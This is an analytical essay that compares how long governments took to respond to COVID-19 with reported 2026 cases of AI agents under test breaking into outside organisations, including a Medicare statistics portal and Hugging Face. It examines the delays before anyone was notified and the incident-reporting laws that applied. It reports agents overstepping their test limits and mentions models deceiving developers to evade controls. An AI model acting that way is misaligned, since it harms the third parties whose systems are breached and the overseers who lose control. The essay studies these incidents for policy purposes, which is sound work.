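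This result is partly an artefact, because both intervals start on the same date. Suppose three countries all pass 80 on 25 March and all reach their peak on 15 April, but the virus arrives at different times:

| First case | Days from first case to index above 80 | Days from first case to peak |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | 54 | 75 |
| 20 February | 34 | 55 |
| 10 March | 15 | 36 |

Counted from the first case, each day sooner to a high index goes with a peak exactly one day sooner, even though the three governments acted on the same day and their outbreaks peaked on the same day. *Evaluating the impact of stay-at-home orders* also counts both intervals from the first case and reports a slope of about one day, which the shared start date would produce on its own. The control for when governments first responded removes only some of this problem from Ma and colleagues' estimate, because first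 cases still came on different dates within each period.

The data also end on 1 May 2020, when cases were still rising in South and Central America, southern Asia and most of Africa, so the highest counts recorded there by then were not true peaks. A late peak doesn't necessarily mean a worse outbreak. Japan took 96 days to peak and Singapore 115, but Japan had far fewer deaths per head that spring than Italy, which peaked sooner.

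### Deaths and delay across countries

Deaths are a better test than the date of the peak. *Does the timing of government COVID-19 policy interventions matter?* (Stephens, Berengueres and colleagues, 2020), which had not been peer reviewed, collected the start dates of 87 policies in 17 countries and compared each delay with the country's mortality. It found no significant correlation for 86 of the policies. The exception was isolating infected people, but with 87 tests about four would look significant by chance.

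This result is weak evidence against the growth calculation, because the study could hardly have detected an effect. It defines mortality as deaths divided by the sum of deaths and recoveries. A country with 100 deaths and 900 recoveries scores 10 per cent, and so does one with 10,000 deaths and 90,000 recoveries. A government that prevented 99 per cent of infections would look no better on this measure than one that prevented none. The 87 policies also include 19 fiscal and eight innovation policies, whose timing had little to do with infections in spring 2020. With 17 countries, only a correlation of roughly 0.5 or more would be statistically significant.

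Tzampoglou and Loukidis compared deaths per million people between March and May 2020 in 101 more developed countries. The median age of the population was the best predictor, followed by temperature and then by how long governments took to introduce their first measures or a stay-at-home order. Countries that had taken measures a month or two before their first case were hit less severely than those that started after it. The average Stringency Index hardly correlated with deaths.

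The result for strictness is probably weak because governments react to deaths. Those with the worst outbreaks had the most reason to impose strict rules, so strict countries can have many deaths even if the rules work. This affects delay less, but many of the countries whose lags are short because the virus reached them late also had younger populations, warmer climates and less exposure to early travellers. Tzampoglou and Loukidis found that the pattern for early measures held among countries with a median age above 35, so age doesn't explain all of it, but early exposure is harder to rule out.

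*Fast-acting countries cut their coronavirus death rates* (Aizenman, 2020) described similar results, also not yet peer reviewed, for 60 countries over the first 100 days. Two weeks after strict measures, death rates had fallen by about 9 per cent in the oldest populations and 3.5 per cent in the youngest. Countries that had strict measures before their first death tended to have fewer deaths, though slowing the virus also delays the first death.

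He also gives countries' peak daily death rates in the spring. Denmark, which locked down before anyone had died, peaked at about 2.8 deaths per million people a day. Sweden, which never locked down, reached 10.6, but Italy and Spain, which did, reached 13.6 and 18.6. So comparing countries that locked down with those that didn't could make lockdowns look useless or very effective, depending on the countries chosen. How early in the outbreak people reduced their contacts explains the order better than whether a country locked down, although the four countries also differed in population density, household size and the number of infected travellers who arrived in February.

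### Moving the lockdown by a week

Researchers can avoid some of the problems of comparing countries by modelling one country twice, once as it happened and once with an earlier response. *Differential effects of intervention timing on COVID-19 spread in the United States* (Pei, Kandula and Shaman, 2020) did this for 3,142 US counties linked by commuting and other travel. It used reported cases and deaths to estimate how quickly the virus spread in each area between 15 March and 3 May, then reran the model with the same sequence of transmission rates starting a week earlier, on 8 March. In the preprint, released in May 2020 before peer review, the earlier start led to about 35,000 fewer reported deaths by 3 May in the model, a reduction of 54 per cent (95 per cent interval 44 to 64). The reduction was 86 per cent in the New York area. Starting on 1 March reduced modelled deaths nationwide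 by 89 per cent.

In *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States*, Pei and colleagues estimated what would have happened if Americans had reduced their contacts a week earlier for any reason, not the effect of issuing a particular order earlier. They acknowledge that economic worries, slow decisions and a public not yet aware of the danger would have made an earlier reduction difficult. A Johns Hopkins review of the paper criticises the model for treating all measures as one, which limits what policymakers can learn from it, and warns that the results apply mainly to densely populated areas.

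The UK Covid-19 Inquiry gives an estimate of about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July 2020 if lockdown had begun on 16 March. Johnston reports that this estimate came from Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College, and it matches the paper by Knock and colleagues, which Ferguson co-wrote. They estimated that an earlier lockdown would have reduced first-wave deaths from 48,600 to 25,600. The interval for the lower figure is 15,900 to 38,400, so the reduction could have been anywhere from about 10,000 to about 33,000.

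| Study | Place and end date | What the researchers moved | Fewer deaths | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pei and colleagues | United States, 3 May | All changes in transmission | 35,000 | 54% |
| Knock and colleagues | England, 1 July | The lockdown | 23,000 | 47% |
| Arnold and colleagues | England, 1 June | Distancing advice and lockdown | 34,000 | 74% |

Arnold and colleagues' 74 per cent is almost exactly what the growth calculation gives for a doubling time of 3.6 days. Their model assumes that cases grow by a fixed percentage and then shrink by a fixed percentage, so the growth rate largely determines the effect of acting a week earlier. The model therefore adds little beyond an estimate of uncertainty. They also applied the same fatality rate to all cases, although they note that care homes had a nearly separate epidemic, which the measures would have done less to stop. Their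 estimate for hospital deaths alone, about 21,000, is more reliable.

Knock and colleagues modelled care homes separately and found that infections there kept rising after the lockdown began. Care homes accounted for about 28 per cent of deaths by August, which partly explains the smaller reduction. Another likely reason is that by 23 March people had already spent a week following advice to avoid contact, so moving only the lockdown earlier changed less than moving both the advice and the lockdown.

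The inquiry used one of the lower estimates, though it is reasonable to be wary of a figure from Ferguson's team, which had urged early action in March 2020 and had a reputation at stake. Arnold and colleagues, a group led from the University of Leeds, used a much simpler method and estimated a larger effect. They also cite two other British estimates, by Dagpunar and by Dropkin, of 28,000 and 30,000 fewer deaths in the United Kingdom.

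However, these models share assumptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. In *Cross-Country Comparisons of Covid-19*, observed British deaths fall outside the model's 95 per cent interval on only three days. The model therefore describes the rise and fall in deaths accurately, but a model that attributed the fall to the wrong cause could match the data just as well.

Comparing London with the rest of England gives a rough check on whether the timing of lockdown mattered. Knock and colleagues estimated that the epidemic began about two weeks earlier in London and the South East than elsewhere, but the whole country locked down on the same day. London had 96 deaths per 100,000 people in the first wave, against 86 in England as a whole, even though infected Londoners were only about two-thirds as likely to die at the start of the epidemic. Dividing deaths by fatality rates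 suggests that nearly twice as large a share of Londoners caught the virus, which supports the idea that the stage of the outbreak at lockdown mattered.

But two weeks of growth at the English rate would have produced about 15 times as many infections, not twice as many. The estimated start dates may be wrong, or growth in London may already have slowed by late March. The model's results suggest slower growth in London, where a further week's delay would have increased deaths by 117 per cent, compared with 248 per cent in the North East and Yorkshire. Either way, the simple doubling calculation is best treated as an upper limit over periods longer than a few days.

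Models of other countries give similar results for short delays. Dehning and colleagues' *Inferring change points in the spread of COVID-19* found that moving distancing measures in Germany by five days changed total cases at least threefold, according to a review, *Transmission dynamics model and the coronavirus disease 2019 epidemic*. The review also cites Yang and colleagues, who estimated that China would have had about 41,000 cases by the end of April if it had acted five days earlier, and 352,000 if it had acted five days later. These figures imply that cases doubled in a little over three days.

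### Avoided or only postponed?

The English and American estimates count deaths only up to May, June or July 2020. Knock and colleagues warn that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave, because fewer people would have had immunity by the autumn. They add that the government could have prevented this by imposing its autumn restrictions earlier. The 23,000 is therefore an estimate of lives saved in the first wave, and whether those people would have survived the winter would have depended on later decisions.

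This objection is weaker than it first appears. Immunity did little to end the first wave, so the infections that an earlier lockdown would have prevented gave the population little protection. Postponing infections also had value, because treatment improved and a long enough delay allowed people to be vaccinated first. Knock and colleagues estimated that the share of infected people who died fell from 1.00 to 0.79 per cent during the first wave, probably because doctors had learned to treat the disease better and hospitals were under less pressure. British regulators authorised the first vaccine in December 2020.

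The objection that early lockdowns only postponed the epidemic would be stronger if a country could sustain only one short lockdown. A government that imposed it in early March and then lifted every restriction, with the virus still circulating, would mostly have delayed the same epidemic. British advisers who worried about fatigue were relying on a similar idea. But *Optimal timing of one-shot interventions for epidemic control* cautions against assuming too readily that a measure can't last, because people may tolerate much more if the disease turns out to be deadly. It also considers whether a government should hold back a measure while it learns more about a disease. Waiting is sometimes right, but an epidemic that grows as fast as COVID-19 did in early 2020 leaves effectively no time to learn before deciding.

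### Government orders or voluntary caution?

The best-known sceptical work is *A Literature Review and Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Lockdowns* (2022), by the economists Jonas Herby, Lars Jonung and Steve Hanke. It concluded that lockdowns had "little to no effect" on COVID-19 mortality. The average reduction in mortality was 0.2 per cent in studies of Europe and the United States based on stringency indices, and 2.9 per cent in studies of shelter-in-place orders. A working paper from ETH Zurich, *Comment on "A literature review and meta-analysis of the effects of lockdowns"* (2022), objected to the subject and conduct of the analysis and argued that it could not support such strong conclusions. The economists defended their work in *A Reply to "Comment on 'A Literature Meta-Analysis'"* (2023).

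Their estimates have since risen. In their 2023 book, *Did lockdowns work?*, published by the Institute of Economic Affairs (IEA), a free-market think tank in London, the stringency studies gave a 3.2 per cent reduction in deaths, which the IEA translated into 1,700 deaths prevented in England and Wales. Adding up the effects of specific measures gave 10.7 per cent, or about 23,000 deaths prevented in Europe. The peer-reviewed version, *Were COVID-19 lockdowns worth it?* (Herby, Jonung and Hanke, 2024), finds a "relatively small effect". The estimates aren't very stable, ranging from 0.2 to 10.7 per cent depending on the version and method, but all are much smaller than the modellers' estimates.

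The book's figure for a whole continent happens to match the inquiry's for one extra week in England, but the two measure different things. Herby and colleagues define a lockdown as at least one compulsory measure, and their 3.2 per cent compares stricter policies with milder ones such as Sweden's, not with doing nothing. They estimate what legal compulsion added, on average, to what people would have done anyway. The models estimate what would have happened if the whole change in behaviour had come sooner. Lockdowns may have added little by late March, when most governments ordered them, even if reducing contacts two weeks earlier would have saved many lives.

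Arnold and colleagues' estimates give the sceptics some support. Case growth in England slowed from about 21 per cent a day to 6 per cent after the government advised people to keep their distance, and cases began to fall, by about 4 per cent a day, only after the lockdown. On these figures, more than half of the slowdown came before the lockdown could have had a visible effect. Arnold and colleagues assume that policy caused both changes, arguing that an epidemic rarely slows on its own while most people can still catch the virus. Immunity cannot explain the slowdown if most people were still susceptible, but frightened people may also stay at home without being told to.

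Estimates that ignore voluntary caution can be implausible. According to the project page on anti-contagion policies, South Korea would have had 11.5 million more cases by 6 April without any policies, when it had 9,924 confirmed cases. Those extra cases would be more than a fifth of the population, and South Koreans would surely have changed their behaviour long before cases reached that level.

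If voluntary caution slowed the virus, as sceptics argue, then earlier caution would have slowed it earlier, so there is still a case for acting early. There is good evidence that reducing contacts a week sooner during rapid growth would have prevented a large share of first-wave deaths. The size of that share is much less certain, as is whether governments needed to order people to stay at home to achieve it. Knock and colleagues found that in England only national lockdowns consistently brought the average number of people each case infected below one, but their study can't fully separate the effect of the orders from the effect of the fear that accompanied them.

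An early order may matter more than a late one because people are not yet frightened. By 23 March, many people in Britain had seen reports from Italian hospitals and changed their plans, so the order added less than it would have two weeks earlier. People might have ignored an earlier order, though, because there was little visible danger, as Pei and colleagues acknowledge. New Zealand's early lockdown suggests that people will comply if the government explains the reason, but ministers there could point to Italy, which a government acting in February could not have done.

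## How long did governments take to learn of AI incidents in 2026?

In 2026, AI systems under test at American companies got into the computers of outside organisations. In the best-documented case, almost twelve weeks passed before anyone told the government concerned. That delay came before the government could begin deciding how to respond. The lags that researchers measured for COVID-19 mostly show how long ministers took to decide, because every government could follow the news from Wuhan in early 2020.

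As in an epidemic, the delay runs from a start event to an end event. The most important measure here is the notification lag, the number of days from an incident until someone tells the affected organisation or its government.

Four cases became public between July and September. In June, an OpenAI agent (an AI model that carries out a task by itself over many steps) got into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations in tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. In September, Google confirmed an incident from a test in May. Dashes in the table mark missing dates.

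| Incident | Event | Developer learned | Affected party learned | Public disclosure | First official action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | 15 September (agency took the portal offline) |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | By 16 July | 16 July | Early September (a US senator opened an inquiry) |
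| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | — | — | 30 July | — |
| Google | May | — | — | September | — |

The public learned of the Hugging Face attack 5 days after it began and of the Medicare breach after 97 days. For Anthropic's earliest breach, the lag was between 91 and 120 days, because the start date is given only as a month. For Google's, it was between 93 and 152 days, because both the start date and the date the public learned of it are given only as months.

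The lag for the Hugging Face attack is short because Hugging Face noticed the attack itself. It announced the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026. In Australia, government systems failed to detect the breach, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the investigation would also look at why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). When the victim doesn't notice, the lag depends on when the developer finds out and what it does next.

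### Where the time went in Australia

The Australian dates are unusually precise because the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament on 23 November, after a request from Senator Fatima Payman. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out the dates in order.

Albanese put the delay at 84 days, and most news reports repeated that figure. Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* counts from 18 June to 10 September, which mixes two time zones. The agent got in at about 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in California. OpenAI's email arrived at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September Australian time, which was 9 September in California. The delay was 83 days in either time zone. The extra day matters little here, but taking the start and end of a COVID-19 lag from sources that date events differently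 is the same mistake.

| Step (Australian time) | Date reached | Days since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Agent gets into the portal | 19 June | |
| OpenAI's security team documents the incident | By 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 10 September | 29 |
| Agency staff read the email | 11 September | 1 |
| Agency confirms the weakness, tells the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) and takes the portal offline | 15 September | 4 |
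| Prime minister's office and AI Safety Institute learn of it | 19 September | 4 |
| Albanese announces it | 24 September | 5 |

The longest step was the 54 days OpenAI took to discover what its own agent had done. Information Age reports that OpenAI found the incident while reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a blog post that relies on OpenAI's statements and the *Guardian*, adds that the Hugging Face incident prompted the review. If Hugging Face had not caught the July attack, OpenAI might have found the June one much later or not at all.

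OpenAI then waited 29 days before writing to the agency. It said it had been "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI wanted to finish its investigation and send the agencies a detailed report, and later accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The agency didn't need a finished report. Its own staff confirmed the weakness within five days of the email, so a rough warning in mid-August would have let them close the portal a month earlier. The delay probably did little damage this time, because officials rated the breach "low" in impact and found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, according to Information Age.

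On 16 September, six days after the email, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, along with six reports, none of them about Medicare. Under the framework, according to a ministerial aide's email quoted by Information Age, OpenAI would publish incidents that were ready for disclosure within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Counted from 12 August, those deadlines would have fallen on 20 and 28 August. But according to Tom's Hardware, incidents affecting a third party go on a "Slow Track", for which OpenAI promises only an initial notice "as soon as possible". This leaves no fixed deadline for the cases in which an outsider most needs to know. Giving the owner time to fix a weakness is a good reason to delay publishing it, but not to delay telling the owner.

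The Australian government accounted for the last 14 of the 97 days. OpenAI had written to a public tip-off inbox that staff checked once a day, and a weekend followed. Services Australia told ASD, the country's digital intelligence agency, on 15 September, and briefed the minister's advisers two days later. On 18 September officials told the minister, Katy Gallagher, in writing that the breach had no regulatory implications.

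Nobody told Australia's AI Safety Institute, set up that year, until an aide to the minister asked on 19 September whether it was involved. The aide suggested contacting it "as we will get asked when they were advised". The government learned of the incident after 83 days if we count an email arriving in an inbox, 88 if we count word reaching the intelligence agency, and 92 if we count word reaching the prime minister's office and the institute, which had the most relevant expertise.

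The tabled documents also show that Services Australia was in contact with OpenAI earlier than Bot Mutiny reports. According to Information Age, ASD contacted OpenAI's Australian team on 16 September, and Services Australia held several discussions with the company on 19 September. Bot Mutiny, citing the *Guardian*, says Services Australia first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September, but that was the date arranged for a call with OpenAI's security team in San Francisco.

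Officials did not rush to publish either. On 18 September the agency's security chief wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to say anything publicly unless both sides agreed.

Once the story was out, the government quickly set up a taskforce under the prime minister's department to review how it handles AI-related cyber incidents and consider whether anyone had committed an offence. According to Tom's Hardware, the taskforce's findings will inform planned legislation on AI standards, which Information Age expects in 2027.

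### How far four cases can be trusted

Four incidents are too few to average, and they are not a random sample. Each became known because a victim noticed it or a developer chose to report it, sometimes under pressure from an earlier disclosure. Incidents that neither side has noticed are missing, much as undetected infections are missing from the count of first cases. All four involved systems from American developers, which may reflect who investigates and publishes more than where incidents happen.

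A count made in early December also misses recent incidents that were slow to become public. For example, a breach in October that took as long to emerge as the Medicare one would become public only in January 2027. The typical lag could therefore be longer than these cases suggest.

There is also a bias in the other direction, which makes the lags look longer. Developers searched their old records after the Hugging Face attack, so the summer's disclosures included incidents that were already months old. If companies now check their tests as they run them, later lags should be shorter, but the public dates don't show whether companies are doing this.

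### What the law requires

Three sets of rules now impose reporting deadlines, and all of them count from when the developer learns of an incident, not from when it happens.

The European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" since August 2025. The reports go to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, which gained the power to fine these developers in August 2026. The Act's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The code also requires further reports at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. The Act sets a separate deadline for high-risk systems, such as those used in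 hiring or medical devices, but it has little bearing on these cases.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, gives developers of the largest models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an authority if lives are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and allows 72 hours.

How a law defines an incident matters more than the number of days it allows for reporting one. In California, an incident counts if stolen model weights or loss of control of a model causes death or injury, or if harm results from a "catastrophic risk", which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over a billion dollars of damage. It also counts if a model deceives its developer to get around controls and this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless it happens in a test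 designed to provoke such deception. New York's definition closely follows California's.

The Medicare breach meets none of these conditions. The Hugging Face attack might meet the deception condition, but it took place during a cybersecurity test, and OpenAI could argue that the test invited such behaviour. Based on public information, the Anthropic and Google incidents would probably not meet any of the conditions either. New York's law could not have covered any of the four incidents because it was not yet in force.

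The European code comes closer. Its five-day deadline applies to events like the Hugging Face break-in, so OpenAI would have had until 25 July to report. Anthropic's three breaches plausibly qualify too, and Google's would depend on its severity. The Medicare breach is doubtful, since the agent reached statistics and file names on one portal outside Europe. The Act may also not cover any of the four cases, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. That exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, and an internal test whose agent reaches live websites has features of both.

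Suppose, generously, that each deadline had applied to the Medicare breach and that OpenAI had reported on the last permitted day:

| Rule | Latest report | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 72 hours | 15 August | 57 |
| EU code, five days | 17 August | 59 |
| California, 15 days | 27 August | 69 |
| What happened | 10 September | 83 |

Even the strictest rule would have left a lag of eight weeks, because OpenAI itself did not know for 54 days. Only closer monitoring of agents while they run could shorten that period. The reports would also have gone to regulators in the EU, California or New York, and none of these rules obliges a developer to tell the affected organisation or a foreign government. Australia would have benefited only if a regulator abroad had passed the news on.

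The United States has no national equivalent. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper Delo on how the two superpowers might tame AI, points out that no federal law or regulation requires AI developers to report safety incidents, and that bills that would do so have stalled in Congress. Leading American companies promised to find and fix safety problems in an accord they signed at the White House in September, but the accord doesn't require them to notify regulators and sets no deadline. A government group called the Super Intelligence Force is working on ways to report breaches, but it has no regulatory powers.

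### The channel between Washington and Beijing

In late September, at a summit in Washington, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI risks. The White House described the summit's results in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs did so in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The American side calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and the White House said they would be held by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

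The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, gave more detail in New York on 10 November. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

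A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in the public statements about who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Without a threshold, each government decides for itself which incidents are serious. A rule like California's would have kept three or all four of the year's incidents out of the channel.

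Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping the technology under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Both sides promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. They left the detailed work to the next round of the dialogue. Officials were preparing that round, set for 27 November, within the existing trade talks, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by the Taiwanese news outlet UDN.

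Gilad Abiri proposes that the dialogue go further than alerts, with the two governments next discussing what developers must do before they release a system. His opinion piece, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), appeared in the Chinese business outlet Caixin three days before that date.

The Delo commentary identifies a more basic weakness in the channel. A government can only pass on what it knows, and the leading companies in both countries currently don't give their governments the information needed for this. The Chinese state has far more power to demand it, but splits that power among several ministries and agencies, some of them short of technical staff. The US government has some of the expertise but no legal right to be told. If the Medicare agent had got into a Chinese government website instead, the US government would have had nothing to send for at least 54 days, and after that only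 what OpenAI volunteered.

Relations between the two governments are also tense. The United States tightened controls on Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. On 30 November it warned American firms about the risks of doing business in China. The next day, Beijing accused the United States of smearing China, according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*, an Associated Press report. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

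## What does the COVID-19 spread imply for an AI crisis that crosses borders?

A warning about an AI incident is useful only if the government that receives it acts. The early months of 2020 provide the best record of how long governments take to act when nearly all of them face the same danger. People who study the risks of advanced AI began drawing conclusions from this record during the first wave, and their conclusions differed.

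### Lessons drawn during the first wave

Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, compared the pandemic with a "slow takeoff", in which AI transforms the world over years. Her post, *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020), uses the researcher Paul Christiano's definition, in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A slow takeoff may be safer than a sudden one because institutions could learn from weaker systems, act on warning signs and agree in time that there was a serious problem. Krakovna argued that governments had these advantages with COVID-19 and that most governments wasted them.

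The lessons of SARS did not prepare governments for a virus that people without symptoms could pass on. Western countries had at least a month's warning while the epidemic spread in China, and most did not use it to stockpile protective equipment or expand testing. As late as March 2020, people were calling the virus "just like the flu", and anyone who wanted to act before there was a consensus risked looking hysterical. Krakovna expected the same with AI, because people tend to dismiss each advance as not real AI. She wrote that unless institutions improved, it wasn't clear that a slow takeoff would be much safer than a fast one.

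Her account of SARS is too gloomy for Taiwan, and Tsuei's finding that countries with a past epidemic responded six to ten days earlier suggests that some learning carried over. The years in which governments neglected their stockpiles resemble a slow takeoff. The response lags, however, cover only the ten weeks between the first reports from Wuhan and the closures of mid-March, which is too short a period to resemble one. Whether a government takes 12 days or 33 hardly matters in a transformation that lasts for years, but it could matter a great deal in an acute crisis along the way.

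Sammy Martin was more hopeful. In late February 2020, he commented on Jacob Falkovich's *Seeing the Smoke* (2020), which he credited with alerting him to the danger, and called the outbreak partly a test run for a real existential risk. In June, he agreed in *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks* (2020) that western European governments had planned badly and moved slowly. But he and many others had also failed to foresee how forcefully governments would eventually react. One forecast from 1 March put the eventual death toll at 190 to 760 million. On 19 March, the economist Robin Hanson warned governments not to expect much from copying only a few surface features of China's policy, but Germany and New Zealand copied only parts of it and suppressed their first waves.

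Martin named this the "Morituri Nolumus Mori" effect, Latin for roughly "we who are about to die don't want to". People and governments react strongly to a danger they can see, but can't keep it up once the threat recedes. He thought people grew careful when cases rose and careless when they fell, so in the United States each infected person kept infecting about one other, with very little planning by the government. Anything a government did with foresight added to that effect.

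His scenario for AI follows the same pattern. Over a couple of years, the warning signs increase slightly every day, and a few safety researchers raise the alarm, but hardly anyone listens. People learn little from smaller disasters, and governments say there is nothing to worry about. Then attitudes change suddenly "for no obvious reason", and governments restrict AI development right before the crisis, or when it is already too late.

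Most of this matches the spring of 2020, when many governments did little for weeks and then closed almost everything within a fortnight. The lack of a new reason to act doesn't match, because governments had plenty in March, from Italy's overwhelmed hospitals to the WHO's declaration of a pandemic. In an AI crisis without a comparable burst of news, governments may not change their minds in time.

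The effect has limits. Martin wrote that the same late response would have worked perfectly if each infected person had initially passed the virus to only 1.5 to 2 others, but would have been hopeless against a virus that each person passed to eight. The effect also depends on leaders knowing how dangerous the situation is at the time, and people may react less strongly to a kind of disaster that has never happened.

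A commenter raised a harder problem. People who stayed at home during the pandemic protected themselves as well as others, but avoiding an AI system doesn't protect someone if the danger comes from other people's use of it. Governments would then have to do all the work, including the part that cautious citizens did in March 2020. Another commenter expected late restrictions on AI to last several years at most, because developers would keep finding better algorithms that made the rules obsolete.

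A later review comment on Krakovna's post, apparently her own, falls between the two views. She believed that governments had generally responded faster to the Omicron variant than to the original virus, and hoped that institutions could get better with practice, at least at recognising warnings like those they had already seen. As counterexamples, she noted that the British government delayed a lockdown against the Alpha variant because it did not want to "cancel Christmas", and that Canada and the United Kingdom banned travellers because of Omicron when it was already spreading at home.

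### From lessons to emergency plans

Others have since tried to plan for an AI emergency. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) advised the US government to borrow from counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning, where experts prepare for threats without knowing what form they will take or when they will come. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report for the American research organisation RAND, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control over an AI system should trigger an emergency response. It recommended a shared definition of such incidents, escalation procedures that developers rehearse regularly, and channels through which developers' employees can report concerns.

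*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, makes the fullest use of COVID-19 as a comparison for an AI crisis. It compares the pandemic with the financial crisis of 2007–08 and the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attack, and calls COVID-19 "the failure mode that AI crisis governance must avoid". In the financial crisis, central banks and finance ministries already had emergency powers, experts understood how bank failures spread, and all the major economies were in trouble at once. In 2020, by contrast, the WHO could not enforce anything, expert advice became a political issue, and governments blamed one another and competed for vaccines.

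They conclude that a crisis leads to lasting agreements only where the institutions and expertise already exist. They therefore want governments to draft treaties in advance, with "red lines" for unacceptable AI risks, so that countries could sign them quickly in an emergency. They also want national AI safety institutes to have formal authority in a crisis, instead of only advising.

Wilkinson and colleagues judge the COVID-19 response by how well countries cooperated, but the tracker data also show that most governments took similar measures within the same two weeks without coordinating their closures. For some AI crises, that kind of parallel action might be enough. Wilkinson and colleagues also write that the pandemic produced little or no lasting international architecture. That is slightly harsh, since the amended International Health Regulations had taken effect six months before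 their paper came out.

China already plans for AI incidents and epidemics in the same emergency system. According to Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, the national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Guidelines for generative AI services, issued that September, use the four phases of Chinese emergency law: prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. They sort incidents into ten categories and four severity levels. But Zhang and colleagues find that Chinese rules mostly target harmful content and ordinary security problems, and that preparation for catastrophes remains underdeveloped.

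### What a harm would do in 12, 20 and 33 days

In the data of Ma and colleagues, a quarter of governments had passed 80 on the Stringency Index by day 12 after their first case, half by day 20 and three-quarters by day 33. Suppose governments took the same amount of time to impose drastic measures against a harmful AI system, counting from the first sign of harm. Suppose also that the harm affects 100 organisations at first, and that this number doubles at regular intervals until someone stops it.

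| Harm doubles every | Day 12 (a quarter have acted) | Day 20 (half have acted) | Day 33 (three-quarters have acted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | Over (passed 200,000 on day 3) | Over | Over |
| 3 days | 1,600 | 10,200 | 204,800 |
| 7 days | 330 | 725 | 2,600 |
| 30 days | 130 | 160 | 215 |

The six-hour row is plausible. WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a single day, according to Wilkinson and colleagues. A harm that fast runs its course before any government acts, so differences in how quickly governments respond matter little. Microsoft had released a patch two months before WannaCry, which protected organisations that had installed it. An independent security researcher stopped the spread that evening by buying a domain name. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* argues that governments must escalate early enough for countries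 to contain an incident together. A procedure that begins by calling a meeting would be too slow to do this for a harm that doubles within hours.

Differences in how quickly governments respond matter most when a harm spreads over days or weeks. If the harm doubles every three days, as COVID-19 roughly did, a government that acts on day 33 faces 128 times as much harm as one that acts on day 12. If it doubles every week, the ratio is eight, and if it doubles every month, only 1.6.

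So even slow governments have time to deal with a harm that takes months to spread, if they know about it. The Australian government learned of the Medicare breach after 83 days. If we add that delay to the quartiles, a quarter of governments would have acted by day 95. By then a harm that doubles every 30 days would have grown ninefold, and one that doubles every week would have grown about 12,000-fold.

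The quartiles probably overstate how quickly governments would respond to a sudden worldwide crisis, because many of the fastest had late first cases and acted when everyone else did. If an AI failure hit every country on the same day, governments could not copy their neighbours or learn from weeks of foreign news. But passing 80 meant closing nearly everything, and few AI incidents would call for measures that drastic.

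### The slowest government, or the few that matter

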